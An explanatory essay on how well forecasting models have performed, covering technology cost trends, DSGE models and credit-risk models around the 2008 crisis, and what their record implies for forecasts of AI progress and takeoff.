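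Costs have followed the trends less closely since 2022. Battery pack prices fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or about 16% a year, according to McKerracher's figures for the research firm BloombergNEF. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports annual drops of 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Solar electricity has stopped getting cheaper for now. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) records a rise of 0.6% in 2024, and PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports a further rise from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025.

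Two years of flat costs are weak evidence that the trend has ended. At 10% a year, the cost of solar electricity should have fallen by about a fifth. If that cost is as volatile as the cost of solar panels, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a standard deviation of about a fifth for forecast errors over two years, so an error of this size is ordinary. But IRENA (2026) interprets the levelling off as a sign of maturity and expects slower declines up to 2035.

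The installed cost of solar power fell by more than 10% in 2024, but solar electricity became slightly more expensive because of financing costs and changes in where panels operated and how well they performed. A forecast that is right about equipment costs can therefore still be wrong about the cost of electricity, which is what matters to customers.

Baumgärtner and Farmer deal with this by forecasting each component separately. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen, so they make up a growing share of the total. The researchers expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Farmer also worked on the 2022 study, which rejected cost floors for lack of evidence, but the wind power floor is based on nearly three decades of data.

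Moore's law gives a forecast of $8 for solar power in 2050. At present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth in production has to slow before then. Wright's law accounts for this slowdown and gives $12 to $15. For decades the two laws were almost impossible to tell apart, but their forecasts now differ by more than half.

### Simple methods, complex methods and combinations

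Forecasting competitions test whether complex models forecast better than simple ones on a wider range of data. Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of them since the early 1980s. Competitors receive past values from many business and economic series and forecast later values that they haven't seen.

According to INSEAD Knowledge, simple methods did well in the first three M competitions, but sophisticated ones did significantly better in the fourth, which had 100,000 time series. But SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) notes that the six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than a combination of three simple methods. A hybrid of statistics and machine learning did best, and *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches.

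Combining forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Averaging forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws would achieve little, since their errors are usually in the same direction. Averaging models of AI progress that share the same projections of computing power would also achieve little. The complex methods in the competition also had far more data to learn from than any AI forecaster has.

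### Applying the record to AI

Researchers could forecast the costs of dozens of complicated technologies from simple trends, with errors of roughly known size, so the sceptics' first premise is too strong. This record supports extending AI trends more than it supports building structural models, because the formulas that did well had very few parameters.

AI forecasters have much less historical data, though. METR's time-horizon trend covers about seven years, so under Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast seven years ahead has twice the variance that future shocks alone would cause. If progress changed pace in 2024, only two or three years of data are relevant. With two years of data, a six-year forecast has four times the variance from shocks alone.

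Testing more AIs each year wouldn't solve this. Suppose that researchers measure progress every six months instead of every year. They have twice as many past changes, but they also have to forecast twice as many steps, and each step has half the variance:

(σ²/2) × (2τ + (2τ)²/(2*m*)) = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

More tests can reduce measurement error, but only a longer record gives a better estimate of a random walk's drift.

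The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many years off a forecast date might be. In Farmer and Lafond's data, σ was typically 0.8 to 1 times the average yearly improvement. An error of 3.5σ, the standard deviation in the worked example, is therefore about three years' worth of progress, or about four after allowing for runs of good and bad years. If AI were as regular as the average technology in the study, a six-year forecast from a six-year record would typically miss by three or four years. AI could be steadier or more erratic than that. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and METR's time horizons have grown faster, even at their long-run rate, than the cost of any technology in the study fell.

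A more basic difference is that the hindcasts covered products that already existed. Wright could measure how quickly aeroplanes became cheaper only once factories were building them, and that trend would not have helped predict the first flight. The closest equivalents in AI are trends in the price of computation and in the cost of running a model of fixed ability. To forecast an Automated Coder, someone also has to decide what level of measured ability would be enough, which can't be determined from a cost trend.

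Feedback is the hardest part of AI progress to compare with past technologies. A feedback loop doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. In solar power, lower prices have raised sales and higher sales have lowered prices for decades, yet costs fell at a fairly constant rate. Computers are a closer parallel to AI, since engineers use them to design better computers. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. This gives some support for including faster-than-exponential growth in AI forecasts, but the acceleration in computing took decades to show, so modellers can't use it to estimate how sharply progress would accelerate if AI took over most of the research.

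## Macroeconomic models and the 2008 crisis

Structural breaks did little harm to the hindcasts of technology costs, but economists faced a much larger break in 2008. Although several central banks by then had elaborate structural models that had matched or beaten other forecasting methods for years, almost nobody who used them expected the worst recession since the 1930s.

### How central banks' models worked

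Most of these were dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. They are dynamic because households and firms plan ahead, and stochastic because random shocks upset their plans. General equilibrium means that prices, wages and interest rates adjust until supply equals demand in every market.

A textbook version needs only three equations. Each quantity is a distance from its normal level, and the letters are parameters:

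output = expected output − *a* × (interest rate − expected inflation)

inflation = *b* × expected inflation + *c* × output

interest rate = *d* × inflation + *e* × output

In the first equation, people spend less when borrowing is expensive. In the second, firms raise prices when they are busy or expect other prices to rise. In the third, the central bank raises interest rates when inflation or output is too high. Modellers then add random shocks.

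Without new shocks, all three quantities return to zero. If a shock loses a fifth of its strength every quarter, only 17% of it is left after two years. Nobody can predict the shocks still to come, so a forecast for two years ahead is usually close to normal. The equations also contain no debt, house prices or banks, so a wave of bank failures would not change the forecast unless the modeller entered it as a shock.

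*How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) tested a much larger version that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007. In this model, households form spending habits and own the capital that firms rent, and firms and workers can reset prices and wages only occasionally. The model has seven kinds of shock, and economists estimate 36 of its parameters from data. It still has no financial sector, and nothing stops its interest rate from falling far below zero.

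### What forecasters expected in 2007 and 2008

In October 2007, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast that the American economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, puts the actual figure at −3.3%. Forecasters' errors from 1986 to 2006 implied a 70% chance that growth would be between 1.3% and 3.9%.

Part of this error comes from later revisions to the data, since the first estimates showed only a mild fall in output. Unemployment is a fairer test because statisticians hardly revise the figures. In April 2008, the staff's forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people. Past errors had been within 0.7 points about 70% of the time. If errors followed a normal distribution, the chance of a miss that large would be about one in a billion. It is far more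 likely that errors in the calm years were a poor guide to how large errors could be.

Until the autumn of 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the staff also estimated a less than 15% chance of a recession as deep as the one that occurred. The economist Robert Barro then pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that suffered depressions. Taking this into account raised the estimate to about 50%. *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession* (Ng and Tambalotti, 2012) examines how two calm decades had made such a deep recession look nearly impossible. Barro's comparison used other countries' histories, which contained more disasters.

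These were staff forecasts, not the direct output of a DSGE model, so the errors can't be attributed to equations alone. Edge and Gürkaynak compared the Smets–Wouters model with the Blue Chip survey, an average of about 50 private forecasts. A year ahead, the two gave similar forecasts and both missed the recession. The private forecasters did better as each quarter approached, because they could use monthly figures and news that the model didn't include. They also knew that interest rates couldn't go deeply negative, whereas the model forecast that they would. Models had beaten experts at forecasting energy costs, but in this case the experts adjusted faster than the model once the break from past patterns had begun.

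### Good scores in calm years

Edge and Gürkaynak also tested the model on the years before the crisis, from 1992 to 2006, using only the data available at each date. They compared it with a purely statistical model and with the Federal Reserve staff's own forecasts. The DSGE model usually had the smallest errors, but all three methods forecast poorly. The table shows how much of the variation in outcomes each accounted for after correcting for consistent bias.

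| Forecast | Inflation, this quarter | Inflation, next quarter | Inflation, a year ahead | Growth, next quarter | Growth, a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 13% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| Statistical model | 17% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Federal Reserve staff | 48% | 8% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

Someone who forecast the period's average every time would have done about as well, although nobody could have known that average in advance.

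Edge and Gürkaynak argue that the models forecast badly because there was little to forecast. From the mid-1980s until the crisis, inflation mostly made small, brief moves around a steady level. Good central banking may be part of the reason. A central bank that sees inflation heading for 4% raises interest rates to prevent it, so the only movements left are those it didn't foresee. Even a correct model would then forecast badly, and so would a wrong one that treated inflation as a constant plus random noise.

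They conclude that poor forecasts in those years don't count against DSGE models, which might still be useful for comparing policies. That is fair, but the same reasoning removes the main evidence in the models' favour. If a correct model and a wrong one would have forecast about equally well, then matching the accuracy of the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts was no reason to trust the model in a crisis.

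If two models differ only in that one includes bank runs, they give the same forecasts while no bank is close to failing, and even 60 quarters of data from such a period can't show which is better. Data from calm periods can also favour the wrong model. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, found that a DSGE model with a credit market forecast better than one without it during financial distress, but worse in calm periods. A central bank that chose between them by their scores in a calm decade would have dropped the model that forecast better during financial distress.

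Hindcasts also aren't a fully independent test when they cover years much like the ones the model was designed to explain. This was true of the Smets–Wouters model's successful forecasts, even though they were made without later data. Edge and Gürkaynak suggest that the real test of a model is whether it can explain the first business cycle after its creation.

### Two explanations of forecast failure

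Economists had known for decades that relations in past data can break down. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this often happens because people change their behaviour when policy changes. For example, suppose that when people expect 2% inflation but get 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. A government could conclude that keeping inflation at 4% would keep unemployment at 4%. But workers would come to expect 4% inflation and ask for higher wages, and unemployment would return to 5%.

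DSGE models were partly an answer to Lucas. Their builders tried to model people's aims and constraints, which should change less than their behaviour does when policy changes. But this only helps with behaviour that the model represents. Potter thinks the biggest failure before 2008 was complacency after years of stability, and the models had no lenders who could become complacent. In 1997, two Goldman Sachs economists, William Dudley and Edward McKelvey, had warned that long expansions encourage borrowing and make later financial problems worse.

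Michael Clements and David Hendry, who began publishing on forecast failure in the 1990s, found that structural breaks that shift a series' average level are especially harmful to forecasts, even those from a model that was previously correct.

Suppose that growth averages 3% a year, and that half of any departure from the average carries over into the next year. A forecaster knows this rule exactly:

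next year's growth = 3 + 0.5 × (this year's growth − 3)

Then the average drops to 1% and nothing else changes. Leaving out random shocks, the next three years look like this:

| Year | Actual growth | Old rule's forecast | Error | "Same as last year" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 | 2.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 2.25% | 1.0 | 1.5% | 0.25 |

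The old rule's forecast is a full point too high every year because the rule keeps pulling it towards an average that no longer applies. Repeating last year's figure uses no economics, but it is nearly right by the third year.

A change in the carry-over does less harm. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while the average stayed at 3%, the old rule's forecasts would be too high in some years and too low in others, and these errors would cancel out over time.

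One remedy is to adjust each forecast by the last error. In this example, subtracting one point would make the old rule exactly right from the second year. But when nothing has changed, last year's error was only chance, and correcting for it doubles the variance of the forecast errors. A forecaster therefore has to choose between adapting quickly after a break and forecasting more accurately in calm periods, and neither theory predicts when a break will come.

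### Critics and defenders of DSGE models

In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), Paul Romer objected that DSGE models explain booms and recessions with imaginary shocks for which there is no independent evidence. Data on how wages, prices and output move together also aren't enough to determine which causes which. Modellers settle this by assumption, and a larger model makes the assumptions easier to hide. The Smets–Wouters model gives Romer's objection some support, since 17 of its 36 estimated parameters describe the shocks.

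Alan Taylor, who helps set interest rates at the Bank of England, describes a recent example in *Central reservations* (2026). To reproduce the Bank's recent forecasts, its DSGE model, COMPASS, needed a series of favourable demand shocks that kept inflation from falling too low. The shocks never came, and the inflation forecasts were repeatedly too high. Taylor mainly blames the Bank's practice of using market interest rates as an input. This made policy look tighter than investors really expected, and the unexplained shocks concealed the problem.

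In *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* (2018), Joseph Stiglitz argued that the crisis arose within the economy rather than from an outside shock. Easy credit raised house prices, and higher prices encouraged more lending. A model that represents everyone as one average household can't show this well, because it leaves out who owes money to whom. Stiglitz also thought that models should be judged mainly by how they handle deep recessions, since these do the most damage.

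In *On DSGE Models*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018) accept that earlier models left out the financial weaknesses behind the crisis. They defend the omission by arguing that American recessions since the Second World War hadn't seemed to depend on such weaknesses, and that regulators, bankers and other economists also overlooked the growth of risky lending outside ordinary banks. Economists have since added credit markets and limits on interest rates to the models. *On DSGE Models* also defends the models as a way to compare policies that nobody can try out on a real economy.

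*DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2013) provides evidence that the repairs work. It adds a credit market to the Smets–Wouters model, so that borrowers with weak finances pay more interest, and gives the model current data on credit spreads, the extra interest that risky companies pay. With information from the end of 2008, this model forecast a sharp contraction. It did about as well as private forecasters or better, and much better than the version without the credit market.

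This shows that a DSGE model could represent a financial crisis, but not that one could have predicted the crisis, because spreads jumped after Lehman had failed. Del Negro and Schorfheide also knew by then which mechanism had mattered. But Ben Bernanke and two colleagues had published a version of that mechanism in 1999, so central banks could have used it before the crisis.

The repaired models have done reasonably well since. *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that the bank's DSGE model matched private forecasters in the years after the recession and forecast growth considerably better than the median Federal Reserve policymaker did. But those years were a slow recovery, so they didn't test whether the model could foresee another crisis.

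### Whether other models foresaw the crisis

Dirk Bezemer claimed in *"No One Saw This Coming"* (2009) that some economists foresaw the crisis because they used a different kind of model. The paper lists about a dozen people who had publicly predicted a housing collapse followed by a recession, and had explained why. Bezemer argued that they all paid attention to balance sheets, meaning who owned which assets and who owed which debts.

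Potter agrees that some outsiders did better, and names Nouriel Roubini, who was on Bezemer's list. In a later speech, *Models only get you so far*, Potter says that forecasters had many signals before 2008. The New York Fed's staff had studied the housing boom but found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued. Potter thinks much weaker evidence should have been enough to worry them.

Bezemer's list is still weak evidence for balance-sheet models because it includes only people whose predictions came true. If 10,000 people commented publicly on the economy in those years, and each had a 1 in 500 chance of making such a prediction by luck, about 20 of them would have been right. To show that the method works, Bezemer would have had to count everyone who reasoned from balance sheets, including those who predicted crises that never came.

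Most people on the list also didn't use a formal model. Robert Shiller relied largely on the history of house prices. Peter Schiff, a stockbroker, expected the dollar to collapse, but it rose in late 2008. Wynne Godley fits Bezemer's claim best. His model tracked borrowing between households, companies, government and foreigners, so that every debt was also someone's asset. In 2006, Godley and Gennaro Zezza used this approach to warn that slower household borrowing would bring a long period of weak growth before 2010. They identified a real danger in advance but did not predict a panic among banks.

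Economists who followed debt were therefore watching the right variable. Dudley and McKelvey's 1997 warning also focused on debt, but anyone who acted on it immediately would have waited a decade for the crisis. Knowing that an economy is fragile is useful for deciding how much capital banks should hold, even if nobody can say when a crisis will start.

### The Bank of England after the next large break

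Central banks faced another break in 2021 and 2022, when supply shortages and then Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised prices. British inflation peaked at 11.1%, more than eight percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank asked Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, to review its forecasting.

In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that other central banks' forecasts had deteriorated about as much as the Bank of England's. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common benchmarks. Bernanke most harshly criticized how the Bank produced its forecasts. Some software was out of date, and COMPASS had accumulated so many makeshift fixes that staff struggled to produce alternative scenarios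 or learn from errors.

Each forecast also began as a small revision of the previous one, and staff used judgement to cover up problems with the models. Both habits could hide a structural break. In Clements and Hendry's terms, staff could keep forecasting a return to an old average without noticing that the average had changed. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* gives a likely example. The Bank first assumed that high inflation would be temporary, probably because it was too confident that people would keep expecting low inflation.

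Bernanke's 12 recommendations included that the Bank replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS, investigate forecast errors regularly, and stop assuming that people always expect inflation to return to normal. He said the new system should include detailed models of finance, housing and energy. He also wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios, give less prominence to its central forecast, and drop its fan charts, which showed a range of likely outcomes that widened further into the future.

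Some of these weaknesses were old. Stockton had already said in his *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee's Forecasting Capability* (2012) that shocks revealed problems that were hard to detect, or mattered little, in calmer times. In *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting* (2024), Hendry and Muellbauer welcomed Bernanke's review but thought it exposed deep-seated failings, and they identified others.

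The Bank of England accepted all the recommendations and has carried out some of them. COMPASS is still its central model, with an improved treatment of energy, and as of June 2026 staff were still working on deeper changes to their models. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) separates errors in the inputs from errors in the models. When staff reran the 2021 forecast with actual energy prices, they found that energy accounted for about half of the peak error. Other global factors explained most of the rest. But these factors didn't fully explain why inflation stayed high afterwards, which suggests that the models were missing something about how wages and prices respond to each other.

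The Bank of England has also experimented with scenarios. After war in the Middle East raised energy prices, its April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The July report restored the central forecast alongside scenarios. In November, the Bank raised its forecast of inflation at the end of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0%, according to TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido* (2026). In its November report, the Bank attributed the worse outlook mainly to further rises in energy prices. Better procedures can't remove errors of this kind, because the Bank can't predict wars.

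Taylor argues that scenarios can't replace a central forecast, because each one departs from a baseline, and an error in the baseline affects them all. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of economists' responses, Aikman and Barwell report mixed feelings about losing the fan charts. Aikman notes that people could check over many years whether inflation fell within each band as often as the Bank had said it would. It isn't clear how anyone could hold the Bank to account for its choice of scenarios. RAND's advice to plan for several AI futures has the same drawback unless planners attach probabilities to them.

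### What carries over to models of AI progress

Past data may not reveal that a model omits an important mechanism until that mechanism starts to have an effect. Bank failures had little effect on the American economy between 1992 and 2006, so leaving them out barely reduced the models' accuracy in those years. For the same reason, trend extrapolations of AI progress could fit the years before 2025 very well despite omitting AI's own contribution to research.

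The AI Futures Model includes that contribution but omits data shortages and AI's effect on chip production. It may still fit today's measurements, but during a takeoff a data shortage could make progress much slower than forecast, and AI-designed chip factories could make it much faster. Adding every conceivable mechanism wouldn't solve this, because each one needs parameters that nobody can yet estimate. Modellers can at least list what they have left out and say which way it would move the forecast.

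The economic record also gives reason to be cautious about judging a model by how closely it fits the data. The Smets–Wouters model accounted for 83% of the variation in the next quarter's interest rate, but only 11% of the variation in how much the rate changed. Interest rates move slowly, so their level is easy to forecast. METR's exponential trend likewise fits closely in large part because time horizons have kept growing, so its fit provides little evidence about whether it could predict a change of pace.

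If the pace does change, Clements and Hendry's theory applies to the growth rate. Suppose time horizons used to double every seven months and now double every four, an increase from 1.7 doublings a year to 3. A forecaster who keeps the old figure will underestimate each year's growth by a factor of about 2.4, even if each forecast starts from the latest measurement. Using only recent data would fix this, but the forecaster could then mistake a lucky run of releases, or a change in METR's tasks, for permanently faster progress.

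Lucas's argument applies most directly to forecasts of a policy's effects. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of time horizons. Past data come from years when leading companies could keep buying many more chips. If a government limited their computing power, they might put more effort into efficient algorithms, and progress would slow by less than the model predicts. But better algorithms might depend on large experiments, and then this shift would help very little.

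Modellers could usefully apply the Bank of England's way of examining errors to AI by rerunning an old forecast with companies' actual spending and computing power. If the forecast were still wrong, the error would come from the equations or other parameters, not from failing to predict investment.

Before the 2008 crisis, economists' models pulled every forecast back towards normal and gave a severe break almost no chance. Takeoff models, by contrast, are built around a break, the point at which AI takes over most AI research. They could therefore forecast an acceleration that never comes, or that turns out much weaker. Dismissing a takeoff because past data contain nothing like it would repeat the economists' mistake, but it would also be a mistake to accept a particular takeoff date because breaks do happen, since the possibility of a break doesn't determine its date or size.

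The Bank of England (2024) gave the emergence of AI as an example of a structural change that could make an established forecasting method less reliable. Steady AI trends should still be easier to forecast than inflation was in the calm years, because no institution tries to cancel out every predictable rise in AI ability the way a central bank does with inflation. Takeoff is harder to forecast because AI modellers have no earlier takeoff to study, whereas economists repairing their models after 2008 could draw on a theory of credit from 1999 and on financial crises in many countries.

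## Credit-risk models and the 2008 crisis

Banks and credit rating agencies used formal models to decide which mortgage securities were safe. These models failed, as economists' growth forecasts did, and much of the error came from one parameter, the correlation between loan defaults.

### Slicing a pool of mortgages

A bank that wants to sell risky mortgages can put thousands of them into a pool and sell investors the right to the repayments. If every investor owned an equal share, each share would be as risky as the average mortgage. Banks therefore cut the pool into slices, or tranches, that take losses in turn. For example, the bottom slice might take losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle slice the next 6%, and the top slice the rest. If the pool loses 8%, the bottom slice loses everything, the middle slice loses a third, and the top slice loses nothing.

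Rating agencies judged many of these top slices nearly risk-free and rated them AAA, the highest rating. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that about 60% of such products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

### Five loans

Suppose a pool contains only five loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is:

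0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0000003, or about 1 in 3.2 million

If the loans always default together, the chance is 5%, or 1 in 20. Each loan is equally risky and the arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the answers differ by a factor of 160,000 only because of the assumption about how defaults are related.

Loan defaults are partly linked. Some borrowers stop paying because of illness or divorce, but a recession or a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once. Analysts describe the strength of this link with a correlation, which here runs from 0 for independent loans to 1 for loans that always default together.

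### The Gaussian copula

A copula is a formula that combines the separate default probabilities of many loans into probabilities for what they do jointly. The mathematician David Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, showed how to use one to value securities that depend on several borrowers. The best-known version, the Gaussian copula, uses the bell curve. In its simplest form, each loan gets a score:

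score = √ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck

Both kinds of luck are random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation. A loan defaults if its score is below −1.645, which happens 5% of the time whatever ρ is. When ρ is high, one bad draw of shared luck can make all five loans default.

| Assumed correlation | Chance that all five loans default |
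|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 0.3 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 640 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 94 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

The formula doesn't say which row is right. Someone has to supply the correlation.

The result also depends on the choice of copula. Li wrote that the problem "has no unique solution" and listed several other copulas. One of them, extended to five loans with a correlation of 0.3, makes all five move together 30% of the time and independently otherwise. The chance that all five default is then 1 in 67, about 65 times higher than with the Gaussian copula at the same setting. The choice of copula is a source of model uncertainty, in addition to the parameter uncertainty about ρ.

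*Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009) gave Li too much of the blame for the crisis by making his formula famous in *Wired* as the one that killed Wall Street. Li called the assumption of independent defaults "obviously not realistic", and showed that J. P. Morgan's CreditMetrics system already used an equivalent formula. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) draws on 114 interviews to trace the development of a family of such models.

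### Where the correlation came from

By the early 2000s, banks were also buying the middle slices of many mortgage securities, pooling them, and slicing the new pool. They called the results collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Most of a new pool could get an AAA rating even though everything in it was rated around BBB, near the bottom of what cautious investors would buy.

This was possible only if the correlation between the securities was low. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) reports that the agency Standard & Poor's used 0.3 and that Moody's used a similar figure. Standard & Poor's had first chosen 0.3 for companies in the same industry, partly because it gave ratings similar to those from an older method. An employee recalled that too few mortgage securities had defaulted to provide data for a reliable estimate. The figure of 0.3 looked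 cautious because one analysis of mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had found a correlation in losses of only 0.06, but house prices did not fall nationally in those years.

One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made these CDOs unprofitable to build. In about 2006, a few analysts at one agency estimated the correlation from the underlying mortgages and got about 0.8. They didn't pursue the result because they knew their method was crude and rating these CDOs was another group's job. In the five-loan example, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 makes a loss on the top slice almost 50 times as likely.

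There was good reason to expect a high figure, because each mortgage security already contained loans from across the country and the bad luck of individual borrowers had mostly averaged out. The main remaining risk was shared, such as a national fall in house prices, and pooling the securities again couldn't remove it. The agencies had separate teams rate the mortgage securities and the CDOs, and together the teams counted the benefit of diversification twice.

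### How small errors grow

Slicing also magnifies errors in the estimated default rate. If each of the five loans has a 10% chance of default instead of 5%, and defaults are independent, the top slice is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely to lose money as estimated. If five such slices go into a second pool that is sliced the same way, its top slice is 32⁵, or about 34 million, times as likely to lose money.

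Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic case with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and the correlation within each pool was 0.2. They divided each pool into three slices, with the middle slice absorbing losses between 6% and 12% of the pool. They then combined the 40 middle slices into a second pool and divided it the same way. With these settings, the middle slice of the second pool earned an AAA rating.

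Raising the simulation's default probability to 7.5% lowered the repackaged security's rating to around BBB, and raising it to 10% halved the security's expected value. The top slices of the original pools barely lost any value in either case. The simulation assumed that bonds in different pools defaulted independently, so it understated how fragile real mortgage CDOs were.

MacKenzie compares the default rates that Standard & Poor's model assumed in 2006 with how subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had performed by July 2009. These securities contained loans to people with weak credit.

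| Rating | Assumed three-year default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

The AAA row shows that the supposedly safe slices did not all collapse, contrary to a common story about the crisis. In *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) admitted to having repeated this story and quoted a study by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, which found that AAA subprime securities had lost only 0.42% of their value by December 2013. That is still a lot for an AAA security, and investors in 2009 could not have known that losses would stop there.

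The CDOs built from middle slices did far worse. Over 80% of mortgage CDOs from 2007 formally defaulted, which usually meant the pool was no longer worth enough to cover even its top slices. MacKenzie cites an estimate that CDOs of this kind lost $290 billion in total. Better models could have reduced the damage. Luo, Tang and Wang found in *CDO (Mis)Pricing* (2009) that a model with a hidden factor shared by all borrowers would have given fewer securities an AAA rating, provided it had enough historical data.

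### Lenders who changed their behaviour

The default rates used in these calculations were also wrong, partly because lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. Suppose two people have the same credit score and want the same loan, but one expects to lose their job. A lender that will sell the loan has much less reason to find this out than one that will keep it, because investors see only the score and a few other figures, and pay the same for both loans.

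Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this effect in subprime mortgages. In 1997, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much other information.

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, before lenders began selling most of their subprime mortgages, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, but the model predicted about 6%. For 2006 loans, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low. Adding each new year's data reduced that error to 15.1 points.

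Falling house prices caused part of the error, but about half of it remained after Rajan and colleagues accounted for them. The model also worked well when they fitted it to the earliest loans and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders' incentives had hardly changed. From 2003 on, errors were largest for loans with little paperwork, where a lender's own enquiries matter most. Nobody recorded those enquiries, so the evidence is indirect, but it fits Lucas's warning that past relationships can break down when people's incentives change.

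### Moves of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The fund's losses were separate from the mortgage ratings, but the remark shows how people can mistake a model's failure for bad luck.

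Some commentators took a loss of 25 standard deviations to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the odds in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*. If daily losses follow a bell curve, a loss of 5 standard deviations or more should occur on one trading day in about 14,000 years. A loss of 25 standard deviations should occur once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

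It's much more likely that losses don't follow a bell curve. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this defence, saying that a more realistic curve would still make the event absurdly rare, but some such curves don't. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that produces more extreme values, a loss of 25 standard deviations occurs about once in 300 years.

Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to argue that an event that is nearly impossible under a model is evidence against the model. His example is the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners blamed its 1998 collapse on a "10 sigma" event. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the event. If someone before August 2007 thought the bell curve a million times as likely to be right as the t distribution,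 a single 25-standard-deviation day would shift the odds to more than 10¹²⁶ to one in favor of the t distribution.

This would show that the t distribution was far better than the bell curve, but not that it was right. A less extreme surprise is weaker evidence. The AI Futures Project's model gave a chance of less than 4% to the speed-up its builders inferred in November 2026, so the speed-up would favor a rival model that had given it 40% by at least a factor of ten.

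### Incentives and careless use

Many people reject the idea that honest mathematical mistakes caused the crisis. mathbabe's *Nate Silver confuses cause and effect, ends up defending corruption* (2012), a post by a professional modeller, attacks a popular book on forecasting for treating the ratings as a modelling failure. It argues that people in the industry had good reasons to want bad models.

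Plenty of evidence supports this view. The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings, and rating these securities brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006. Coval and colleagues quote a rating-agency analyst who complained that the agency's model missed half of a deal's risk, and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In March 2007, staff at the agency Fitch told an investment firm that their model assumed rising house prices and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2% for an extended period.

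But greed doesn't explain everything. MacKenzie notes that the share of a typical subprime security rated below AAA shrank only from about 24% to 19% before the crisis, a small change compared with default rates 12 to 300 times higher than expected. When the agencies rated CDOs built from slices of other corporate CDOs, a single team handled both layers and examined the underlying debts directly, even though it had the same reasons to please its customers. Banks also kept many of the top slices themselves. Citigroup wrote off $34.1 billion on mortgage CDOs, which it would probably not have held if everyone there had known they were bad.

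The two explanations are compatible. Nobody could measure the correlation well, and a low value was very profitable, so even if the analysts chose 0.3 in good faith, their employers had little reason to check it.

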